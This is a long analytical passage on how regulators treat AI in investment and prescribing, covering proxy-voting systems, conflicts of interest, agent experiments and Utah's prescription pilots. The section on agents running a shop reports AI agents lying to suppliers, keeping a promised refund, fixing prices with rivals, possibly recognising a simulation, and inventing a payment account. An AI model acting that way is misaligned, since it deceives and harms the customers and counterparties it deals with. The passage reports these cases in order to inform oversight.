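In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule requiring brokers and advisers to evaluate conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology (Swan and Appelman, 2025, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*). Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put their own interests first. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), any future rule on the subject would have to start from a new proposal.

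The general duties still apply, and SEC examiners check whether firms meet them. Their priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include whether a firm's algorithms produce advice that suits the investor's profile, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). Following an executive order, the agency now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the legal standards are the same. Examiners will also look at how advisers monitor these systems in trading, according to Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026).

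Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, has encouraged firms to experiment with AI. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI and the Future of Investment* (2026) reports that he invited them to propose pilot programmes or request no-action relief, an assurance that SEC staff will not recommend enforcement. Jarvis's *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (2026) reports that by October he was telling advisers not to wait for guidance that might arrive "too limited and too late". Advisers who experiment are still bound by their fiduciary duty if the experiment goes wrong.

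FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, applies its existing supervision rules to AI. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, discusses AI agents separately and warns that they may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that the firm cannot reconstruct what happened. The report suggests that firms consider where a human should intervene and how to log and restrict what an agent does.

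Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI, including the duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers, rather than write new ones. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI and how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

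The Monetary Authority of Singapore released more detailed draft guidelines on AI risk for consultation in November 2025, and they explicitly cover AI agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do and match the controls to the risk. Their boards and senior management would be responsible for all of this.

All four regulators assume that a regulated firm stands between the software and the client. That assumption is weakest when a saver connects a general-purpose AI agent to her own brokerage account. The broker carries out the orders, the developer says it only supplied software, and perhaps nobody has accepted a discretionary mandate. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have pressed the SEC on such trading, including the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage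 AI Agents*. A registered adviser using the agent for her would owe her care and loyalty, but when she uses her own agent, she may have only the developer's terms of service to rely on.

### An AI member on Mubadala's investment committee

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with about $370 billion under management, has an AI system called MAIA on its investment committee. The fund announced the plan in December 2024, as reported in *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025* (Kamel, 2024), and in 2025 its chief executive told a conference in Pittsburgh that the committee now included an "AI copilot". *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* (Chourasia, 2026) dates MAIA's introduction to early 2026, but the system was already in place by then, and only a fuller description of its work appeared that year.

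Waleed Al Muhairi, the deputy chief executive, gave that description in The National's *How an AI bot changed the way Mubadala invests* (2026). MAIA summarises proposals, checks whether a valuation is in the right range and presents the case against investing. Al Muhairi calls it a member of the committee, but he does not describe it casting a vote. On the five-level scale, MAIA's role is to advise. It has a weaker position than VITAL in Hong Kong, where the board had promised not to invest without the software's support.

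Arguing against a deal is a sensible job for software. By the time a proposal reaches an investment committee, a team has often spent months on it and wants it to succeed, and a junior analyst may be reluctant to tell the deputy chief executive that it is a bad idea. The committee could still come to treat MAIA's objections as a formality and approve deals without seriously considering them.

Al Muhairi said that MAIA had improved the fund's investing and "more than earned her keep", but admitted that it makes mistakes. He gave no figures, and reliable ones would be hard to produce. A fund may hold a private company for ten years before it knows whether the purchase was wise. If the committee rejects a deal on MAIA's advice, the fund has no gain or loss to measure, so somebody would have to follow the company for years to learn whether the advice was good.

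MAIA also deals with outside teams that pitch investments to the fund, according to The Circuit's *Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund's 'AI copilot' at conference in Pittsburgh*. That saves the committee time, but after several rounds of MAIA's questions, people seeking Mubadala's money can learn to write proposals that meet the software's criteria.

### Casting shareholders' votes

Managing someone's shares usually includes voting them. Shareholders elect directors, vote on executives' pay and approve mergers, and a fund manager votes on behalf of the savers whose money bought the shares. Because a large manager may hold shares in several thousand companies, most managers have relied on proxy advisers, which research each meeting and recommend how to vote. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business.

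In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm stopped using proxy advisers for American companies and turned to an internal system called Proxy IQ. The system manages the voting process, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*. The Journal put the unit's client assets at more than $7 trillion, while ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives over $4.5 trillion under management. Either figure makes the unit one of the largest shareholders in the world.

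Proxy IQ is also formally an adviser. *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (The Daily Upside, 2026) says that portfolio managers use its data to guide their votes. Its actual level of authority depends on what happens when a portfolio manager does nothing. If no vote is cast until she chooses one, the system advises. If the system chooses the vote but she must approve it before it is cast, the system decides subject to prior approval. If its recommendation goes through unless she objects, and she never opens the file, the system has decided alone.

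Daly made a similar point about human proxy advisers in the SEC's *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech he gave days after JPMorgan's decision became public. He said that many investment managers use an adviser's recommendation as their default vote, and that everyone knows how much effort it takes to override a default. He asked whether clients get the benefit of a manager's expertise if its votes on unusual matters almost always match the adviser's. That question applies equally to AI agents, which Daly was enthusiastic about using for the same work, provided that humans review the output and the agents do not replace human judgement.

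Rough arithmetic suggests that a firm of JPMorgan's size could afford a real review. If each of the 3,000 meetings has ten items and a human spends ten minutes on each item, the review takes 5,000 hours. If most of the work falls in 60 working days in spring, with seven useful hours in each, the firm needs 12 people. A manager with a hundredth of the assets may hold shares in nearly as many companies and could not easily spare 12 people.

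*Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a design that would cut the work by reserving human judgement mostly for the "last 10%" of cases. In the example above, that leaves 3,000 votes for humans. This is only safe if the software correctly identifies the hard cases. In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, Sadowsky (2026) imagines a system that confuses a board's chair with a disgraced executive of the same name. The software might classify a vote against her re-election as routine, so nobody would review it. Sadowsky, who sits on three boards, adds that companies have no general way to appeal against such a vote before the manager casts it.

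#### A conflict that outsourcing used to hide

JPMorgan's move may make voting more varied. Rourke Reed (2026), in *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers*, suggests that if every manager builds its own system, companies will face many different policies instead of two dominant ones. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, worries instead that the bank has replaced the old gatekeepers with itself. He has a point, because outside advisers did more than save time. Daly recalled that SEC staff, in letters the agency has since withdrawn, told managers they could avoid their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes.

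JPMorgan could face those conflicts if it hoped to arrange a company's next bond issue while its asset managers were voting on the chief executive's pay. An outside adviser has conflicts too, but it is not trying to arrange that bond issue. When an internal system recommends how to vote, clients have to trust that nobody with an interest in the bond issue chose the system's voting policy. The bank could partly justify that trust by logging every change to the system's settings and giving its dealmakers no access to them.

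Managers can also vote less. On 2 December 2026, the SEC (2026) published guidance confirming that advisers and clients may agree not to vote, to copy the votes of other shareholders (which the SEC calls mirror voting), or to pass the choice to the fund's investors. A manager that keeps the authority to vote must still use it in the client's best interest, as the National Law Review's *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers* (2026) explains. Mirror voting gives more influence to the shareholders who still make their own decisions. If holders of half a company's shares mirror the other half, a manager in that other half with 5 per cent of the company's shares controls 10 per cent of the votes that shareholders decide for themselves. Any software that advises this manager gains the same influence.

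### Client, firm and developer

The teachers want the best return for a risk they can bear. The firm that manages their money wants that too, since good results bring in clients, but it also wants fees and may have funds of its own to sell. The company that built the underlying model wants customers, commercial partners and a higher valuation. An employee with divided loyalties at least knows about them, but a preference for the firm or the developer can enter software in several places, some much easier to find than others.

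The firm's instructions are the most obvious way for an automated adviser to end up putting the firm's interests ahead of its clients', and this has already happened without a language model. Charles Schwab's automated adviser kept part of each client's portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank, which lent the money out at a higher rate than it paid clients. Schwab told clients that the amount was determined by a careful method of building portfolios. The SEC found that Schwab had set it according to how much the firm wanted to earn, and that the firm's own data showed the cash would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. In 2022 Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Testing for software errors would not have exposed the problem, because the program did what the firm intended.

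A list of products can have the same effect even if nobody tells the software to favour anything. In October 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026) announced that 55ip, a company it owns, would bring its tax technology into Claude for Financial Advisors, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic. The announcement is not improper, and advisers may find the technology useful. But an adviser who asks such a tool for help with a client's tax bill will naturally start with the options it offers. If those include one asset manager's product but not a cheaper rival's, the client may pay more even though the software has compared the available choices fairly. To notice this, the adviser would have to know what is missing from the list.

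Conflicts of interest that arise in training are the hardest to find. Suppose a developer trains a model on feedback from users who prefer confident recommendations, and those recommendations tend to involve buying something. The model might then trade too often, which costs clients money and earns brokers commission. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, and no document would record it. American law usually deals with conflicts by having the firm disclose them and get the client's informed consent, but that would not help much here because a firm can't disclose a conflict it doesn't know about. The withdrawn SEC proposal would have required firms to look for such conflicts.

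Ownership adds another complication. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm in which Mubadala holds shares, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026). It is also building its own AI agents to improve its investment decisions. There is no evidence that either activity has distorted the other. But if an investor used one developer's model to value that developer against a rival, it would be sensible to repeat the valuation with the rival's model, and to worry if each model rated its own developer more highly.

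Firms can run similar checks on ordinary products by giving the system two descriptions of the same fund, identical except for the seller's name, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Over a few thousand trials, a small preference for the firm's own brand would show up. The test works whether the preference came from training or from a line in the instructions, but it will not reveal a product left off the list of options.

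### Agents that ran a shop

Several experiments in which AI systems ran a small business or a trading account show failures that a test of financial knowledge would miss. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, put a version of Claude in charge of a real office shop. Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. The research company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a trading contest with real money, while Yu, Li and You's *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tracked pretend portfolios at live market prices.

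| Experiment | Capital | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | About $1,000, real | About a month | Fell below $800 |
| Vending-Bench (2025) | $500, simulated | Until the business failed or the run reached its limit | Best model averaged about $2,200; the one human tested made $844 |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | $500, simulated | One simulated year | Averaged about $8,000 |
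| Alpha Arena, first season (2025) | $10,000 for each of six models, real | 17 days | From a gain of 22 per cent to a loss of 63 per cent |
| *LiveTradeBench* (2025) | Simulated, at live prices | 50 days | Rankings of 21 models as chatbots did not predict their returns |

The shop in Project Vend lost money mainly because the agent was too obliging. It gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and when someone requested a tungsten cube as a joke, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also told customers to send money to an account it had invented. When one customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it didn't accept the offer and said only that it would keep the request in mind.

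Anthropic's second phase used newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive, and the weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared. Anthropic credited the improvement more to the tools and procedures than to the chief executive, which had much the same weakness as the shopkeeper it supervised. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An investment firm that asks one copy of a model to check another copy's trades should expect the same problem.

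The business could still have got into legal trouble. Staff nearly persuaded the agent to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids. The agent also suggested hiring a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Both ideas might look reasonable to someone who knew business in general but had never had to check these laws.

In Vending-Bench, the best model beat the only human participant on average, but its runs varied enormously. In some of them, an agent misread a delivery date, concluded that the business had collapsed and never recovered. One reported the machine's routine $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Average performance is therefore not enough to judge whether a model can manage a pension fund, since it could do well for four years and give everything away in the fifth.

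By February 2026 the weakness had changed. Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a simulated year, and it earned far more than earlier models. It also promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, lied to suppliers about its other offers, and agreed prices with competitors in a multi-agent version of the simulation. Andon Labs thought the model might have realised it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to predict how it would treat real customers. The result is still directly relevant to loyalty, because the agent pursued a higher balance, as instructed, at the expense of everyone else. If a firm tells its software to maximise fee income, the software could treat the teachers as the model treated that customer.

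### Why a good month proves little

Alpha Arena gave six leading AI models the same market data and let them bet on cryptocurrencies with leverage, or borrowed exposure. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22 per cent, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5 per cent. The other four lost between 31 and 63 per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-5 in last place. These results don't necessarily show that Qwen3 Max was the best investor or GPT-5 the worst.

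Seventeen days is too short a period to support that conclusion. Suppose a coin's price has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, of 50 per cent a year. Variation grows with the square root of time, so over 17 days it is 50 × √(17/365), or about 11 per cent. Five times leverage raises that to about 54 per cent, more than twice the winner's 22 per cent gain. If six traders with no skill entered the contest, the best of them would on average finish about 1.27 standard deviations above the typical result, a gain of nearly 70 per cent. The real contestants often held similar positions and changed their leverage, so the true figure would differ, but luck could easily have produced the whole ranking.

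Nof1's follow-up contest used American shares, and an experimental version of xAI's Grok won. An earlier Grok model had lost almost half its money in the first season. The new version may have been much better, or the market may have changed, and two short contests aren't enough to tell which.

The problem is nearly as bad for ordinary funds. Suppose a manager has the skill to beat the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Statisticians often require a result about two standard errors from zero before they rule out luck. The standard error after *n* years is 10/√n, so the manager needs 3 ≥ 2 × 10/√n, or about 44 years of returns. No version of an AI model will last that long, because developers replace their models within months, and the record of last year's version is only weak evidence of how this year's will perform.

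Testing on historical prices covers more years, but a language model trained on documents up to 2025 may "predict" the crash of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020 from memory, because those documents describe them. *LiveTradeBench* avoids this problem by testing live, which is its main merit. But a live test shows how a system behaves in a crash only if one happens during the test.

A short track record is more useful for finding faults than for proving skill. One afternoon can be enough to learn that an agent ignores a position limit or invents an account number. Trustees deciding whether to hire the three-post system should look first at its errors, its costs and how well it follows the mandate, and give very little weight to a good quarter.

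### What limits and reviewers can catch

Suppose the teachers' fund has £500 million, of which 60 per cent is in shares. The system makes 600 trades a day. The 60 largest average £100,000 and the other 540 average £5,000, so it trades £8.7 million a day. The trustees set three limits. No holding in a single company may exceed 2 per cent of the fund, or £10 million. The system stops trading after a daily loss of 1 per cent, and a human takes over the portfolio after a monthly loss of 5 per cent.

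A reviewer with seven useful hours a day who needs four minutes to check a trade can check 105 of the day's 600 trades, or about one in six. If the firm requires her to approve all 600, she has 42 seconds for each, barely long enough to read the company's name and the amount. The obvious compromise is to have her approve the 60 largest trades beforehand, with seven minutes for each. She then sees 69 per cent of the money traded, and the other 540 trades go ahead within the limits.

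The small trades can still do serious damage. They total £2.7 million a day, or £54 million over a month of 20 trading days. If they all bought bank shares, more than a tenth of the fund could move into one industry before the trustees opened their monthly report. Spread over 20 banks, that is £2.7 million in each, well below the £10 million cap unless the fund already held a lot of their shares. The trades would break no rule, and none would look odd on its own. The trustees also need a cap on each industry, and the reviewer would do better to spend half an hour on the day's total change in the portfolio than on one more small purchase.

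Loss limits like these protect the teachers far better against the software than against the market. If share prices fall 10 per cent overnight, the fund loses £30 million, or 6 per cent, and breaks both the daily and the monthly limit before the system makes a trade. Stopping the system prevents new mistakes but leaves the fund holding the same falling shares. A rule that forced the fund to sell would make the loss permanent, even if prices later recovered.

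They give even less protection when many funds use the same model. Suppose 50 funds of the same size each hold the full £10 million in a medium-sized company whose shares trade £25 million a day. A fund that wants to sell without moving the price much might keep to a tenth of daily trading, or £2.5 million. One fund selling alone would need four days, but all 50 would have £500 million of shares to sell and, at the same combined pace, would need 200 trading days. Rather than wait that long, each will try to sell before the others, the price will fall, and the fall will trigger loss limits at funds that had not meant to sell.

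This can happen even when funds do not share a language model. In August 2007, a group of American funds that picked shares by computer suffered sudden heavy losses over a few days. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argued that the rapid sale of one or more large portfolios had pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held. Those firms had built their programs separately but reached similar positions by studying similar data. Funds that rent the same model could end up with even more similar portfolios, although different mandates, instructions and data would keep them from being identical.

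The teachers' trustees could not have predicted this from their own records. Their fund has 2 per cent of its assets in the company, as the mandate allows, and so does each of the other 49 funds. A regulator that collected data on all the funds' holdings could spot the overlap, especially if firms also had to report which model they used. Singapore's proposed inventories would list each firm's AI systems, but someone would still have to combine the lists.

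## Permission to practise medicine

The teachers' trustees can hire an investment firm and let it decide whether a person or a program makes each trade. Clinics have less freedom, because American law normally requires a human with a state licence to authorise a prescription, no matter how much of the work software does. In most of the country, the system with three posts could not lawfully grant the 71-year-old woman's request for another three months of her blood thinner.

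Doctronic's system in Utah renews prescriptions, although press reports often call these renewals refills. A refill is another supply under a prescription that is still valid, whereas a renewal is a new authorisation after the old prescription has run out. Michelle Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, and that pharmacists generally do not qualify.

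### Licensing a doctor and approving a device

An American doctor must show she is competent before a state licenses her, by finishing medical school, passing a series of national exams and treating patients under supervision for at least a year, usually longer. The licence then allows her to diagnose and prescribe across almost all of medicine, and the state relies on her to recognise when a case is beyond her. If she turns out to be careless or dishonest, the state can restrict or revoke her licence, and moving to another clinic will not get it back.

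Approval of a medical device covers one product and its stated uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees drugs and devices, assesses whether the product does what its manufacturer intends safely and well enough. In 2018 the agency let a company sell IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics, the software detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. It is permitted to check for this one disease and to recommend either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in a year, but it can't prescribe anything.

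A system that renews prescriptions resembles both a doctor and a medical device. It questions a patient, weighs the answers and authorises a drug, as a doctor does, but a company built it and can replace it overnight. A doctor changes little in the month after she passes her exams, whereas a licence for software might describe a version that no longer exists. The FDA can partly solve this problem by approving a defined set of future changes in advance. It would still have to consider each stated use, and a system that renews 190 drugs has many uses.

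Congress has exempted some decision software from medical device rules, but only if it supports health professionals who can check the reasons for its recommendations themselves. That exemption is hard to apply to a chatbot that deals with patients directly, especially one that sends prescriptions to the pharmacy before a doctor reviews them.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah agreed not to punish Doctronic for using software that has no medical licence. A 2024 state law created the Utah Office of AI Policy, which can relax existing rules for a limited, supervised trial. The office says it needs the agency that regulates the industry to agree. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

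The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, all the parties had signed it by late October 2025. The licensing division promises to take no action over the software's renewals as long as Doctronic follows the agreement. It also excuses the software from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Doctronic must log every decision for review, but a log on the company's servers is little help to a family doctor who wants to know why her patient is still taking a drug.

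The agreement also protects doctors. The division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the software, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. Patients can usually tell from the name on a prescription whose licence is at risk if it was careless. Under this agreement, being named does not by itself put such a doctor's licence at risk, and the software has no licence that could be revoked.

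The state kept some power over the company. Doctronic has to report every month. The agreement was to last 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. Losing the whole programme would hurt Doctronic at least as much as losing a licence hurts a doctor, but it would also cut off every patient who was using the service safely. An injured patient can still sue, since the agreement waives none of her legal remedies.

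### How a renewal works

The woman would first create an account and prove her identity. She would photograph her pill bottle or an old label, and the software would match the name and read the drug and dose. It would then check Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, for anything more recent. If the database showed a different dose, the case would go to a doctor.

Next the software would ask why she takes the drug, whether it is working and whether she has had side effects. It would also ask about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it would approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they did not, or if they conflicted, it would pass her to a doctor. She could ask for a human at any stage. The pharmacist would see that an AI system had produced the prescription and could refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

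The service costs $4 per renewal, and Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the software to a doctor's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The software may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. It may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, which do not include injectable drugs or controlled substances such as opioid painkillers.

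The list appears less cautious than the state describes it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and several statins, which lower cholesterol, and the same document explains why kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally set by blood test. Doctronic asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient's memory of a test is a poor substitute for the result.

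#### How many patients doctors check

The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, counted across all classes of drug. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards. After that, they review between 5 and 10 per cent of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both report a more demanding rule, under which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class.

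The difference is large because the list has at least nine classes, so 250 reviews per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews. If 250 patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, only two or three would be for apixaban or rivaroxaban, the two modern blood thinners on it. Two or three cases are too few to show whether the software handles blood thinners safely.

Rare errors are hard to detect even if all the drugs are counted together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, and each patient asks for one renewal. The chance that the first 250 contain no such mistake is 0.999 to the power of 250, or 78 per cent. Over the first 1,250 patients, the chance is still 29 per cent. A clean record at that point would be reassuring about common errors but very weak evidence that the software doesn't make rare, fatal ones.

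The software may also change between the phases. Doctronic promises in its proposal to keep improving it by feeding clinical outcomes back into its training. That is sensible engineering, but the version that eventually renews prescriptions on its own may differ from the one that doctors checked. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello has warned about this kind of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool without the scrutiny it received at first.

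### Why 99.2 per cent is weak evidence

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Both of the company's founders are among the study's authors.

The leading diagnoses matched in only 405 cases (81 per cent), while the treatment plans matched in 496. Since the diagnoses differed in 95 cases and the plans in only four, the software and the doctor chose the same treatment in at least 91 cases where they disagreed about what was wrong. This can be reasonable, since a cold and a mild sinus infection may both call for rest and a painkiller. But it suggests that matching treatment plans was a fairly easy test.

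It also tested a different job. An urgent-care doctor works out what is wrong with someone who has just fallen ill, and the treatment often lasts a few days. In a prescription renewal, the diagnosis is usually settled, and the hard part is judging whether a drug that suited the patient last year still does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that this depends on changes in, for example, kidney function, blood pressure and mood, which neither a pharmacy database nor a single chat reliably captures. It also concedes that incomplete information does the most harm in long-term illness. The database would show that the woman with the ulcer had collected her pills every month, but not that she had become anaemic.

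When most renewal requests are safe, a dangerous system can still agree with doctors most of the time. If 2 per cent of requests should be refused, a program that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 98 per cent of the time and miss every dangerous case. A better test would include several hundred patients who should not get their drug and count how many the software caught.

### The medical board's objection

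The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, asking it to suspend the programme immediately. The board had heard about it only after the launch. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the letter, arguing that each renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to look for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians made a similar case to the board's chair, adding that a request for more pills can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

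The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role is advisory. They added that the board should have agreed its letter in a public meeting.

The state's reply is convincing about the first phase. If a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, suspending the programme would not restore a missing check. The reply is much less convincing about the third phase, when most renewals would go out without a doctor's review. The state mainly described how the programme worked at the time, although the board had objected to what it would become.

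The state made a better argument in a memorandum two weeks later, saying that ordinary practice falls well short of the board's description. Doctors covering for colleagues often work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and in Utah a pharmacist can give an emergency supply of most drugs without a doctor's approval. The office admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the pharmacist can see the patient and may remember her. An article in Drug Topics (2026) makes the same point about lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, noting that a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, which Doctronic's software cannot do.

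#### Safeguards for blood thinners

The memorandum proposed changes in response to some of the board's criticisms. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing any of the main blood thinners, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding, signs of a stroke, planned operations, and drugs such as aspirin or ibuprofen. A single "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days. The patient would see a doctor at about day 90, and a doctor would then review her case twice a year. She would also need current blood tests on file.

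These rules would help the 71-year-old woman considerably. She would get one month's supply instead of three, and blood tests might reveal slow bleeding from an ulcer that the questions alone might miss. The proposed questions cover black stools and unusual bruising but not stomach pain, and an ulcer can hurt for weeks before it bleeds. If she takes ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, the prescription database will not show it, so the software has to rely on her to mention it.

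The office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. It decided against this because many patients have no regular doctor and therefore no usable record. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse both for their reasons. This keeps the service open to people with few alternatives, though the software will have the least information about them.

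### The first five months

Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals that Doctronic's software recommended, according to results the state published in May 2026. In the other 9 per cent, the doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare.

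The second review could only make the software look better, because second doctors examined the renewals that a first doctor had questioned but not the ones that a first doctor had approved. They would probably have questioned some of the approved renewals too. The result does show that doctors disagree with each other about renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software about as often as with each other.

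The software referred 28 per cent of requests to a doctor. Doctors thought 31 per cent of those referrals were overly cautious, so about nine in every hundred requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But that could also lead the software to approve some of the other nineteen in every hundred, which doctors agreed they should see. The state's AI office said publicly that it was not rushing to make the software less cautious.

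The reviewers mostly judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If it never asked the woman about her stomach, a doctor reading the transcript might not notice the omission. Agreement figures also don't measure what happened to patients afterwards. By about April the Utah Office of AI Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measures of outcomes for later phases. The office has since begun an independent review. Seven months after the launch, the programme was still in its first phase.

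### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let software write first prescriptions. The software, a $4.99-a-month app from Nolla Health, is for patients with mild or moderate acne. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that the patient scans her face and answers questions about her medical history. The app then scores the severity of the acne and recommends one of eight topical treatments.

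Under the trial's agreed phases, doctors review every case at first but need to review only a tenth in the final phase. Accounts of the trial conflict because WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes the start, when doctors must review every case, while TechSpot's headline refers to the intended end, with prescriptions "without direct human oversight".

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
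| What the software may do | Renew an existing prescription | Write a first prescription |
| Drugs | About 190, including blood thinners | Eight acne treatments for the skin |
| Doctor reviews before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 prescriptions |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5 to 10 per cent each month | At least 10 per cent each month |

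Nolla's system has wider powers, but over much less dangerous drugs. Nolla's chief executive says the worst side effects of the eight treatments are dryness and irritation. The greater danger is a wrong diagnosis. What looks like a stubborn pimple is occasionally a skin cancer, and a patient who has been given a cream for it may wait months before seeing a clinician.

Nolla's software can advance only if it catches every case needing immediate referral, but it may easily meet that condition by luck. If one patient in 100 needs such a referral, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 patients will, and the software would then pass without being tested on such a case. Utah could fix this cheaply by adding test cases with photographs of skin cancers and other conditions that people mistake for acne.

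### Federal silence and state bans

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal ones, and federal law still applies under its agreement with Doctronic. The company's executives consider the software to be practising medicine, which states regulate, and in an interview with the Associated Press they would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In January the FDA declined to comment on the programme, saying the matter was outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

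A regulator's decision not to intervene doesn't mean it has found the software safe. The software needs a licence if it practises medicine, and probably needs federal approval if it is a device that makes treatment decisions. It has no licence, and Doctronic won't say it has sought approval. It operates because the state has promised not to enforce the licensing requirement and the FDA has shown no interest in requiring approval. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might keep deferring to states, as it has over medical marijuana, or might eventually require authorisation.

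The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in Congress in January 2025, would require both kinds of permission. It would count an AI system as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if state law authorises it to do so and the FDA has approved or cleared it. Utah's programme might fail both tests, since a promise not to enforce the law may not count as a law that authorises software to prescribe. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

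Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, favours a licence designed for AI. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) he criticises the state's approach as a "flawed regulatory playbook". Utah is considering something similar to such a licence, alongside three other models. The state describes a sequence in which the FDA evaluates a system's training, the state monitors the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division then supervises it as it does doctors. This would divide the work sensibly between the federal and state governments. Deciding how much of the residency a system must repeat after an update would be the hard part. Companies will put off improvements if they must repeat all of it, but if they need not repeat any, the results will soon apply only to obsolete software.

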